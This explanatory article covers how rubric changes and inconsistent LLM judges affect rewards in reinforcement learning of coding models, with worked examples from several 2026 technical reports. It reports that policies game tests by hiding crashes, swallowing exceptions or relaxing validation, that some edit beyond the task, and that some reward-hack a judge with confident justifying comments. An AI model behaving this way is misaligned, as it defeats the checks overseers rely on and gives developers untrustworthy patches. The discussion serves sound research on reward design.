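# Rubric drift and judge nondeterminism in long coding training runs

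## How can a coding model's reward change while it is being trained?

Rubric drift and judge nondeterminism can both make the scores used to train a coding model inconsistent. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a programming task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and one complete attempt, including its tool calls and final patch (the set of changes to the code), is called a rollout. In the simplest setup, automated tests produce the score. Some teams add a judge, a language model that reads the rollout and applies a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Rubric drift is a change during training in what the rubric rewards, either because someone rewrote the text or because the same text came to be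 applied differently. Judge nondeterminism means that an unchanged judge gives different scores to identical input. Because the policy learns only from the scores, either problem can change what it learns.

### Two patches that pass the same tests

Suppose a library's date parser crashes on an empty string. One patch adds a three-line check. Another adds the same check, rewrites the error handling in a neighbouring module and adds a configuration option that nobody requested. Both pass the tests, so a reward based only on test results reinforces both equally. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that patches like the second require more review and rework from developers, which the tests do not measure. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, counts unrelated edits as a type of failure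 because they complicate review and often hide regressions.

Coding models often make edits that the tests don't require. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took 7,660 test-passing patches from 18 models, reverted each block of changed lines separately and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, an average of 11% of a patch's code blocks were unnecessary for passing. Of the unnecessary blocks that the researchers probed further, 89% changed how the program behaved. Human developers did slightly worse on this measure, with about 14% of their code blocks unnecessary. But the models did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers on a second check, which also counted a block as needed if it reproduced the behaviour of the developer's own patch.

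Project maintainers find further defects in patches that pass the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, because the code was poor, broke other code or failed at its core function. That estimate allows for the reviewers' inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may perform differently.

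A judge can look for what the tests miss. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) treats rubric scores as a complement to checkable rewards, useful even when a task has a correct answer.

### How verdicts become a reward

Rubrics entered the evaluation of language models gradually, as the prompts for judges grew more detailed; Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, finds it hard to credit any single paper. The common formula for using them in training comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For a rubric with *k* criteria,

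reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is the judge's verdict on one criterion (1 if the rollout meets it, 0 if not), and w is that criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between tasks whose rubrics differ in length. An ordinary test reward is the special case of one criterion with weight 1, where the verdict comes from running the tests.

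Gunjal and colleagues sorted criteria into four categories and gave them fixed weights: essential (1.0), pitfall (0.9), important (0.7) and optional (0.3). They phrased pitfalls positively, so that avoiding the mistake earns the weight. An invented rubric for the date parser, with one criterion from each category, would work like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Focused patch | Sprawling patch |
|---|---|---|---|
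| Fixes the cause of the crash | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids changing behaviour outside the parser | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the conventions of the surrounding code | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Documents the new behaviour | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 |

*Rubrics as Rewards* ran experiments in medicine and science, but not in coding. For each of about 20,000 prompts per field, a language model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. A small policy, Qwen2.5-7B, then produced 16 responses per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The best version beat a baseline in which the judge gave each response a mark from 1 to 10, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The 31% figure deserves some caution because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the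 HealthBench evaluation.

The version that did best overall gave the judge all the criteria with their importance labels and left it to weigh them and return a single score. Gunjal and colleagues found the explicit weighted sum easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. In a separate test on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, policies trained on rubrics written with a reference answer in view scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for policies trained on rubrics written without one. Changing the criteria alone can evidently alter what a policy learns, at least in medicine.

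In coding, a team must also decide how to combine the rubric score with the test result. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes multiplying the two for a subset of its coding tasks, so a patch that fails the tests earns no reward even if its rubric score is high.

### How a reward becomes a push on the policy

A reward of 0.69 does not by itself tell the training algorithm whether to encourage a rollout. The algorithm needs a baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, takes the baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same task. The policy produces a group of rollouts, and each one receives an advantage:

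advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards spread around their mean. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

In an example with four rollouts on the date parser, two are the patches above, with rewards rounded to 0.9 and 0.7. A third passes the tests by hiding the crash and earns 0.4. The last fails the tests and earns 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.34.

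| Rollout | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage | Advantage from tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused patch | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.18 | 0.58 |
| Sprawling patch | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Patch that hides the crash | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.29 | 0.58 |
| Patch that fails the tests | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.47 | −1.73 |

With tests alone, training would encourage all three passing patches equally. Adding the judge makes training favour the focused patch and discourage the one that hides the crash.

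The exact values depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. The calculation here divides the summed squares by four; dividing by three, as statisticians often do for samples, would lower the top advantage from 1.18 to 1.02. Implementations also set a small minimum for the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all four rewards are identical.

Some teams leave out the division. The four advantages in the example would then be the figures in the "reward − mean" column. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this variant, Dr. GRPO, on the ground that the division gives extra weight to tasks that are almost always or almost never solved, since rewards within those groups barely vary. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a group of eight that splits seven to one. The standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples every advantage,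 whereas in an even split it is 0.5 and the division only doubles them.

A uniform shift in reward affects neither version. If a new judge scored all four rollouts 0.1 higher, the mean would also rise by 0.1 and no advantage would change. If it raised only the sprawling patch's score, the mean would still rise, and the focused patch's advantage would fall even though its own reward hadn't changed.

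### Four reasons for a different score

The scores depend on more than the patch. The whole scoring apparatus, from the judge and its prompt to the code that adds up the verdicts, is the grader, and its output can be written as

reward = f(rollout, judge version, rubric version, random draw)

The judge version includes the model, its prompt and its settings. The random draw represents whatever differs between two runs of the same judge on the same input.

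A new judge can change the score even if the rubric stays the same. Under the criterion "Avoids changing behaviour outside the parser", one model may accept a renamed helper function that another counts as a violation. Teams have practical reasons to switch judges, such as faster grading. Dong and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 5, the grader in their initial implementation, with an in-house model that cut grading time from about 2,000 seconds per group to 600.

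A new rubric can change the score even if the judge returns the same verdicts. If the team raised the weight of the pitfall from 0.9 to 2.0 to discourage sprawling patches, the sprawling patch's score would fall from 0.69 to 0.50 and the focused patch's score would rise from 0.90 to 0.93.

The reward can also change without anyone deciding to change it, because the judge may give a different verdict on the same patch. Suppose the judge rereads the sprawling patch and this time finds the outside edits harmless. Its reward rises from 0.69 to 1.00, above that of the focused patch. The flip rate is the share of identical inputs whose verdict changes on a second judging. *MiMo-V2.6* reports such reversals in a security task where the policy had to trigger a known software vulnerability, and its developers used a fixed matching rule there instead of a judge.

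Replacing the judge or the rubric makes the reward non-stationary, meaning that the reward function changes while the policy is learning from it. A patch that averaged 0.69 may then average 0.50. Sampling again from the same judge with the same rubric leaves the average unchanged, but individual scores vary around it, which adds noise to the advantages.

The grader can also seem to have changed when only the policy has, because the policy learns to write different patches and the judge may handle them less well. For example, the policy might start attaching a confident comment to every unrelated edit, explaining why the fix requires it. A judge that reliably caught unrelated edits without comments in the first week may accept the commented ones in the fifth. In the formula, f is the same and only the rollouts have changed. This may be reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward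 without doing the task better. It may also have an innocent cause, such as patches growing too long for the judge to follow.

Researchers knew this problem from reward models, which are networks trained on examples to predict a score. *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise the current policy, and tested retraining it on the policy's recent outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. Retraining changes the grader, so it replaces one source of shifting scores with another. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* describes a penalty that keeps the policy close to the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and argues that fixed rules for checking answers make the penalty unnecessary. A judge with a rubric is not a fixed rule, so the concern about reward models plausibly applies to it too.

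Saved rollouts help to tell these cases apart. A team can keep an anchor set, a fixed collection of rollouts with human labels, and have the grader rescore it periodically. The grader should score the set several times each time to average out random variation in its scores. If the average scores move, something in the grader has changed. If they hold steady while the judge makes more mistakes on new rollouts, the policy is producing kinds of rollouts that the anchor set does not cover.

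### Why long runs are exposed

The judge can change during a training run that lasts for weeks. If the team rents it from an outside provider, the provider may update or withdraw the model. Running a private copy avoids that risk, but the team may still be tempted to switch if a cheaper or more accurate judge appears. *MiMo-V2.6* used a self-hosted grader to keep scoring stable on its tasks modelled on professional office work.

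Long runs also give people time to find faults in the rubric, as thousands of rollouts will expose criteria that reject good patches or accept poor ones. The team must then either leave the fault in place and let the policy keep learning from it, or fix it and change the reward partway through the run. Some systems revise the criteria automatically and continually as the policy improves. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that coupling the criteria to the policy in this way risks feedback loops and drifting criteria.

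Rewards can also change depending on when rollouts are graded. Judging a long coding rollout takes minutes, so a system may grade finished rollouts while the policy is still generating others. If the team installs a new judge or rubric during this time, some of the waiting rollouts will be scored by the old version and some by the new. This does the most harm within a single group. Suppose the new version scores patches 0.3 lower and grades only the focused patch. That patch drops from 0.9 to 0.6, below the sprawling patch at 0.7, and training now favors the worse patch. Scoring the whole group together, as Dong and colleagues do, avoids this error, though two groups in the same training update can still be graded by different versions. A team can trace these mixtures afterwards only if it has stored the judge and rubric versions with every score.

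## How do published coding runs use model judges?

Published coding projects differ in how much influence they give a judge. Xiaomi used a judge for its MiMo-V2.6 models to separate better from worse patches among those that passed the tests. For KAT-Coder-V2.5, Kuaishou added a judge's assessment of the policy's working habits to a reward based mainly on tests. Other teams have used rubrics only to choose among finished patches or to select training examples.

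*MiMo-V2.6* describes two Xiaomi models, Pro with 1.02 trillion parameters and Flash with 310 billion. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash, and judging accounted for 12.7% of Pro's cost. Coding supplied 68% of the tasks. The published timelines cover only 30 steps, but each step used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts apiece, or about 25,000 rollouts, which averaged more than 100,000 tokens each. A grading fault that lasted a single step could therefore distort thousands of rewards.

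### Rubrics written before training

Xiaomi prepared rubrics in advance for some of the coding tasks that the policy already solved often. Tests provide little training signal on such tasks, because when all 16 rollouts pass, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero.

To write a rubric, an agent compared several saved rollouts of the task and studied the task description and the repository. It produced two sets of criteria. The solution criteria cover the quality of the patch, such as whether it handles edge cases and fits the surrounding code. The behaviour criteria cover how the policy worked, such as whether it gathered evidence and checked the effects of its changes. During training, a judge entered each rollout's environment, scored it on both sets and combined the scores with the test result:

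reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score

The reward multiplies the test result, which is 1 or 0, by the judge's two scores, so the judge's errors compound when a patch passes. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and a passing patch gets 0.8 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.72. If the judge scores the patch again and gives 0.1 less on each, the reward falls to 0.56, a loss of 22%. The average of the two scores would fall by only 12%.

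Reusing the same rubrics throughout training prevents drift caused by changes to their text. But the agent wrote them after studying rollouts from before the run, so they may not cover new mistakes the policy makes as its behavior changes.

### Ranking the patches that pass

For the remaining coding tasks, Xiaomi relied mainly on the method that Dong and colleagues call GAGAR, short for Groupwise Agentic Grading for Advantage Redistribution. It applies to groups in which some rollouts pass and others fail. The judge receives the whole group in one workspace, along with the repository and the test results. It can read code and run checks of its own, and it must cite evidence for any negative assessment. It ranks only the passing patches, using the failed ones as context, and starts by giving each passing patch a mark from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

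| Criterion | Weight | Sign of a good patch | Sign of a poor patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 0.30 | Fixes the root cause | Works around the symptom |
| Precise implementation | 0.25 | Changes the right places and covers the required behaviour | Scatters special cases |
| Minimal changes | 0.20 | Stays within the task | Refactors unrelated code |
| No unintended side effects | 0.15 | Preserves surrounding behaviour | Adds risks to core code |
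| Consistency with the codebase | 0.10 | Reuses existing abstractions | Invents its own mechanisms |

Fixed rules then sort the patches into three tiers. A patch enters the top tier if it scores at least 4 on every criterion and has no severe fault in the working process and no unresolved regression. It drops to the bottom tier for a confirmed unrequested rewrite, a workaround aimed at the tests, a score of 1 for its approach, or scores of 2 or lower for both minimality and side effects. All other patches go in the middle tier. Within each tier, patches are provisionally ordered by weighted total, and the judge can revise that order if it gives specific evidence.

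The tier and rank determine a factor, f. In the Flash configuration, the best patch in the top tier gets 1 and the others there get 0.9. Factors in the middle tier run from 0.85 down to 0.4, and every patch in the bottom tier gets 0.2. Multiplying the advantages by these factors alone would reduce the total encouragement that the group's successes receive, so GAGAR scales them back up:

new advantage = λ × f × old advantage

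λ = (sum of old advantages) / (sum of f × old advantage)

Both sums cover only the passing rollouts. The old advantage is the test reward minus the group mean, without division by the standard deviation. Failed rollouts keep their old advantage.

The four date-parser rollouts from the earlier example show the effect. Three pass, so the mean is 0.75 and each passing rollout starts with an advantage of 0.25. Suppose the judge's marks put the focused patch in the top tier, the sprawling patch in the middle and the patch that hides the crash at the bottom. Their factors are 1, 0.85 and 0.2, so λ is 0.75 / 0.5125 = 1.46. The last column of the table shows the result if the judge rereads the group and decides that the sprawling patch contains an unrequested rewrite, which moves it to the bottom tier.

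| Rollout | Tests alone | Sprawling patch in the middle tier | Sprawling patch in the bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused patch | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Sprawling patch | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Patch that hides the crash | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Patch that fails the tests | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.69 |

The second reading more than halves the sprawling patch's advantage. It also changes the other three advantages, although the judge's scores for those rollouts stayed the same. Even the failed rollout's advantage changes, because the Flash configuration caps λ at 1.5, where the formula would have given 2.14. After applying the cap, the software subtracts the group mean again so that the advantages sum to zero.

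The judge's verdicts therefore matter most near a tier boundary, where a small difference in marks can lower a patch's score from 0.85 to 0.2. The same difference within the top tier may not change the score.

### What a bad grading can do

GAGAR limits the damage from ranking errors. All the factors are above zero, so with pass-or-fail rewards a passing patch keeps a positive advantage however badly the judge rates it. The rubric reward in the earlier example did not guarantee this, and it gave the patch that hides the crash an advantage of −0.29.

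A verdict of cheating has a much larger effect. If the judge confirms that a rollout relied on a leaked or external solution, the system sets its reward to zero and treats it as a failure. In the example, a mistaken finding against the focused patch would change its advantage from 0.37 to −0.45. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed cases stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training, but it does not estimate how many of those findings were wrong.

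When a grading is unusable, for instance because the ranking omits a passing rollout, the system falls back to the advantages from the tests alone. This default is safe because a garbled answer cannot reward a failing patch. But it also means that training favors better patches in some groups and treats all passing patches alike in others. Dong and colleagues do not report how often the fallback occurred.

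Despite the fallback, Xiaomi restarted the Pro run after a network fault following step 14 made the grader unreachable. Some of the run's non-coding tasks depended on a judge for part of their score, which may be why falling back to test results was not enough.

### A faster judge with unmeasured accuracy

The faster in-house judge that replaced Claude Opus 5 is a checkpoint of MiMo-V2.6-Pro saved between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its speed mattered because judging could start only after every rollout in the group had finished. Dong and colleagues do not say that the switch happened during a run.

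They also state that the new judge maintains "good accuracy", but they give no figures to support this. They don't report how often it agreed with Claude Opus 5 on the same groups, or how often it agreed with human reviewers.

Their closest evidence comes from a comparison in which Claude Opus 5 reviewed finished patches for 30 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-development tasks, without knowing which training method had produced each patch. At the last shared checkpoint, it gave the GAGAR-trained policy an average quality score of 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for a policy trained on tests alone. Among passing patches, GAGAR's had an average win rate of 69.8%. Training with the in-house judge had evidently given the policy habits that Claude Opus 5 also rates highly. But the two judges could still disagree on many individual groups, and because both applied the same five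 criteria, the comparison would not reveal any fault in the criteria.

Pro's judge was a frozen copy of the checkpoint that its policy started from. During training, the policy's score on DeepSWE rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, while the judge did not improve. Freezing the judge keeps the scoring consistent, but the policy may come to write patches that the judge has difficulty assessing.

### What the controlled comparison tested

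Dong and colleagues tested GAGAR by training Flash on code alone, once with the method and once with only test rewards. At step 28, the GAGAR version solved 62.2% of DeepSWE tasks and the baseline solved 50.2%. The baseline had scored 58.5% at step 20, and the team stopped it at step 28 because it was getting worse. Compared with the baseline's step-20 score, GAGAR's advantage is 3.7 percentage points rather than 12. The GAGAR run continued and peaked at 63.4% at step 44.

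At step 28, the policy also averaged 112 turns per DeepSWE task, compared with 132 for the baseline. Separate audits in *MiMo-V2.6* found that policies trained without the judge increasingly swallowed exceptions and relaxed validation to pass the tests.

These results are for the whole method, including the judge, the tiers and the redistribution. The experiment did not vary the judge's consistency, so it did not test whether consistency affects the gain. A judge that often contradicted itself might have produced a smaller gain, or averaging over thousands of groups might have hidden the inconsistency.

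A third run kept the quality factors but left out the rescaling by λ. Its DeepSWE score dropped from 56.5% to 48.8% between steps 18 and 20, then recovered to 56.2% by step 28. Its training rollouts grew from 47,000 tokens to 114,000 by step 30, compared with 70,000 for the full method. Dong and colleagues attribute the trouble to an excess of negative advantages. The code that turns verdicts into advantages can therefore make a run erratic, and the baseline became erratic without a judge, so a team whose scores collapse cannot assume that the judge has become inconsistent.

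### How Xiaomi tried to keep scores steady

Xiaomi's precautions varied by domain, and only some of them concerned a judge. For coding tasks with a known correct patch, the team ran the tests before and after applying the patch and required consistent outcomes across eight reruns to screen out flaky tests, which pass or fail at random. A coding agent also attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent compared its own assessment of each patch with the test result. A disagreement suggested that the tests were too loose or too strict.

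Xiaomi checked judge consistency while building its tasks modelled on professional office work. Each rubric for these tasks consists of yes-or-no items. Code checks the items with definite answers, such as a value in a database, and a language model judges the rest. The team had the same model judge items repeatedly and compared verdicts from different models, using disagreement to help identify ambiguous wording. Because a bad criterion can still produce consistent verdicts, a reviewing agent also examined rollouts from stronger and weaker models and revised items that rejected valid work or accepted incomplete work. In training, the self-hosted grader for these tasks was again a MiMo-V2.6 model from the supervised fine-tuning stage.

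Visual design required a different order, so Xiaomi first refined rubrics for individual websites and other designs until the rubrics stabilised, and only then had the judge compare whole groups of designs.

For security tasks, where a judge's verdicts varied from run to run, Xiaomi uses a fixed matching rule. It accepts the policy's input only if the resulting crash matches the original crash report in both the type of vulnerability and the place in the code where the program crashed. The rule takes little compute and always gives the same answer. It works because the crash report defines success exactly, but no comparable record exists for whether a patch is unnecessarily large.

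### A judge trained on human annotations

Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that assesses how the policy produced a patch. Most of the reward comes from rules, which give the most weight to passing all the required tests, penalize faults such as malformed tool calls, and give partial credit for useful progress in failed attempts. The developers found that rules could not capture whether a policy had tested its work adequately or changed strategy sensibly after a failure, so they added a judge for such questions.

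The team wrote the rubric after studying failures in real rollouts. The policy often edited code without first reproducing the bug, scanned large files blindly or skipped relevant tests after making a fix. The team turned recurring failures into criteria with explicit conditions. For example, one criterion applies when the policy fails to run existing tests that cover the reported bug, but not when the repository has no such tests. Such conditions leave the judge less room for interpretation than an instruction to check for "adequate testing".

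The untrained base model did not follow the rubric strictly, so the team trained a judge by reinforcement learning. Human annotators marked which criteria each saved rollout had triggered and explained why. The judge then made its own list for the same rollout and received this reward:

judge's reward = (criteria on both lists) / (criteria on the human list) − λ × (criteria on the judge's list only)

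If the human list is empty, the first term is 1. The λ here is a penalty for false alarms and is unrelated to the λ in GAGAR. If the annotators marked two criteria and the judge reports one of those and one unmarked criterion, its reward is 1/2 − λ, or 0.3 when λ is 0.2.

The penalty determines how readily the judge finds fault. With two criteria on the human list and λ at 0.2, a correct report adds 0.5 to the judge's score and a false alarm subtracts 0.2, so reporting a criterion raises the expected score if it is more than about 29% likely to be right. With λ at 0.5, the threshold rises to 50%. Retraining the judge with a different penalty could therefore change the policy's reward even with the same rubric and human labels. The report does not give the value that Kuaishou used.

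The team also removed ambiguous examples and kept only labels with full supporting evidence. The judge therefore learned from clear cases, but the policy will still produce ambiguous ones during training, and the judge's verdicts probably vary most on those. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* states that training the judge reduced errors from superficial keyword matching, but it does not report the judge's accuracy or its agreement with the annotators.

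Kuaishou used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which would also respond differently from GRPO to a change of judge. In PPO, a second network, the critic, learns to predict rewards, and its predictions serve as the baseline. If a new judge scored every rollout higher by the same amount, GRPO's advantages would not change, but PPO's could be too high until the critic learned the new reward level. During that time, training could reinforce rollouts that were no better than before.

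### Reward errors that did not come from a judge

Kuaishou's clearest numbers on wrong rewards are about the software around the tests. Early in the training of its previous model, KAT-Coder-V2, runs often crashed or improved slowly. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and put considerable effort into adjusting it. An audit then found that the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the code runs, had failed at least once in about 16% of sampled early rollouts.

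One group of bugs corrupted the verifier's output on roughly 6 to 7% of samples. When the framework started a remote sandbox, it set environment variables that could override the system's configuration. Some verifiers then read the wrong values and returned wrong results, in effect reversing the reward. A fix brought the rate below 1%. Timeouts had invalidated another 6 to 7% of rollouts, and better disk space management brought that rate below 1% too.

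After the overall error rate fell from about 16% to under 2%, training collapses became roughly ten times rarer. The team fixed several faults at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from correcting reversed rewards. Still, the results make it plausible that errors in a minority of rewards can disrupt a coding run. The misdiagnosis also shows how easily a team can mistake such errors for a fault in the algorithm.

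### Rewards added while the policy was learning

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) is a rare public account of a team changing the reward while training a coding model. It lists auxiliary rewards for coding style and communication, plus penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished. The developers watched for new behaviour during training and occasionally added rewards in response. For instance, they noticed that the model had begun to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal as its only tool.

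With these additions, Cursor deliberately changed the reward during training. Whether this counts as rubric drift depends on how Cursor computed them. The report does not mention a model judge when describing these rewards, and a simple rule could detect some of the faults. It mentions rubrics only in connection with evaluations, such as one for code quality.

Like Xiaomi, Cursor left out the division by the group's standard deviation. Its developers observed that when every rollout in a group is equally correct, the division greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour. It would also magnify small differences caused only by an inconsistent judge.

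### Judges that never set a training reward

Some rubric systems for code choose among finished patches without updating the policy. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each repository and write a rubric for the task. The rubric covered the scope of the edits, the stated requirements, the integrity of the code and tests, and the expected runtime behaviour. GPT-5 then scored 16 candidate patches against the rubric without running any code, and the system submitted the highest-scoring one.

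On SWE-bench Verified, this method solved 54.2% of tasks with patches from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, compared with 39.6% if patches had been chosen at random. With patches from Qwen3-32B, it solved 40.6%, compared with 22.6% at random. The rubric scores had an ROC-AUC of 0.886 against the tests, so a randomly chosen passing patch would outscore a randomly chosen failing one about 89% of the time.

An inconsistent verdict does less lasting harm here than in training. If GPT-5 misjudges a patch, the system may submit a worse answer to that task, but the mistake does not change the model that writes the next patch. High agreement with the tests is also weak evidence that a judge can distinguish among passing patches, as Xiaomi wanted its judge to do.

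Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify a rubric's objections to patches in a sample of 100 tasks. Where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 classified 54% of the objections as useful, such as a missed root cause or edge case, and attributed the other 46% to faults like redundant or overly specific criteria. If a team used the same scores as a training reward, many of the penalties on passing patches could push the policy in the wrong direction. These percentages are only a rough guide because they come from a language model rather than human reviewers.

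*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) describes using a model judge to build training examples. At each step of a coding task, or after a longer segment, the policy proposed several continuations and the judge picked one. The judge had access to the correct patch and gave equal weight to four human-written rubrics: following the recommended workflow, gaining useful information, planning strategically and avoiding errors. The team kept a finished rollout only if it passed the tests. Training on these examples gave higher test accuracy than training on rollouts selected by test results alone.

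Huang and colleagues advise letting a weaker judge compare whole segments, because the differences between single steps may be too subtle for it. The judge's mistakes in this design affect which examples the policy imitates, but the team can inspect the collected examples, or have them judged again, before training begins. A live run leaves less time for that, because the policy may learn from a doubtful verdict before anyone rereads it.

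### What the developers have not disclosed

Xiaomi names the checkpoint behind its coding judge but does not say whether the judge's prompt and settings stayed fixed throughout the run. Kuaishou has published only some of its judge's criteria and does not say whether it retrained the judge or revised the rubric after the policy started learning. Cursor says it added rewards but does not say at which training steps.

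Neither Xiaomi nor Kuaishou reports a flip rate. Xiaomi must have had some of the data needed to calculate one, since it collected repeated verdicts on its office tasks, but it doesn't describe doing the same for the judge that ranked patches.

Kuaishou had human labels to compare with its judge's verdicts but reports no such comparison on rollouts held out from the judge's training. Xiaomi does not report comparing its judge's rankings with human rankings of the same patches. Readers therefore cannot estimate how many advantages in either run depended on verdicts that a second run of the judge or a human reviewer would have reversed.

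## Why does one judge give the same code different scores?

A judge can score the same code differently because it samples its words partly at random, the server's arithmetic varies with its workload, the provider has changed the model, or the judge looks at different evidence each time. Researchers outside these coding projects have measured how often judges' verdicts differ on identical input, but mostly in domains other than code.

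### Random sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. That token influences all the later ones. If a judge begins its review of a date-parser patch by calling the extra error handling "defensive", it may give a different score than if it had begun by calling it "unrelated".

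A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most probable one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still gave conflicting answers on 7 of 29 questions.

For code, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave three judges pairs of answers to programming tasks, one good and one bad, and asked which was better. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the same prompt and a different random seed. Subtracting the published consistency rates from 100% gives these flip rates:

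| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-based judge | 15% | 7% | 30% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16% | 9% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 41% | 34% | 50% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was no more consistent on test generation than a judge choosing at random, which would flip 50% of the time. The GPT-based judge flipped on 12% of the easy test-generation pairs and 38% of the hard ones. Choosing between two patches that both pass the tests is probably closer to the hard cases, since neither patch has an obvious failure. But the two Qwen models are far smaller than the judges in the large coding runs, so their flip rates may not apply to those judges.

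The study's settings included a temperature of 0.6, so random sampling presumably explains much of the disagreement.

### Rounding at temperature zero

Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, when the software doesn't choose tokens at random. In 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this mainly to how servers group requests.

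The problem starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU, however, gives exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines therefore rejects, for language models, the common explanation that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in a different order each time.

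The server processes requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic split up long sums differently for large and small batches, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers at different times. If two tokens are almost tied for most probable, the difference can change which one is selected, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

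Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the team switched to batch-invariant programs, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

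Differently worded outputs can still give the same verdict, as with those two birthplaces, which are both correct. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured verdicts directly by running four judges ten times each at temperature zero on general chat benchmarks. All four contradicted themselves, with flip rates on pairwise comparisons ranging from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.71% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects batching and related effects but did not isolate the cause, and Thinking Machines did not test judges. Batching therefore probably accounts for most of these flips, but this has not yet been demonstrated.

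Temperature zero can also cause missing verdicts. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies contained no readable verdict, apparently because the judge, running with a minimal reasoning budget, repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Forcing the reply into a fixed format almost eliminated the problem. In training, a missing verdict can change a patch's reward as much as a reversed one, depending on how the software handles an unreadable score.

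### Changes behind a model's name

If a team calls a judge model through a provider's API using a general model name, the provider chooses which version responds and can change it without notice. When the same patch gets two conflicting scores, the team can't tell from the scores alone whether the version changed or the same version scored the patch differently.

Such a shift can be considerable. In Ayyagari's experiment on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions whose answers are scored out of 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answers an average of 8.33, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 7.64. The experiment also used general names for its judges. The server reported the same version for each judge throughout, but the provider withdrew an older Gemini Pro model that Ayyagari had planned to include.

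### Judges that gather their own evidence

When a judge can open files and run checks, as Xiaomi's can, a different token early in a run can change what it investigates. On the sprawling date-parser patch, one run might search for other code that calls the rewritten module and find that the patch breaks some of it. Another might read only the changed lines and find nothing wrong. Both verdicts would be reasonable given what the judge had read in each run.

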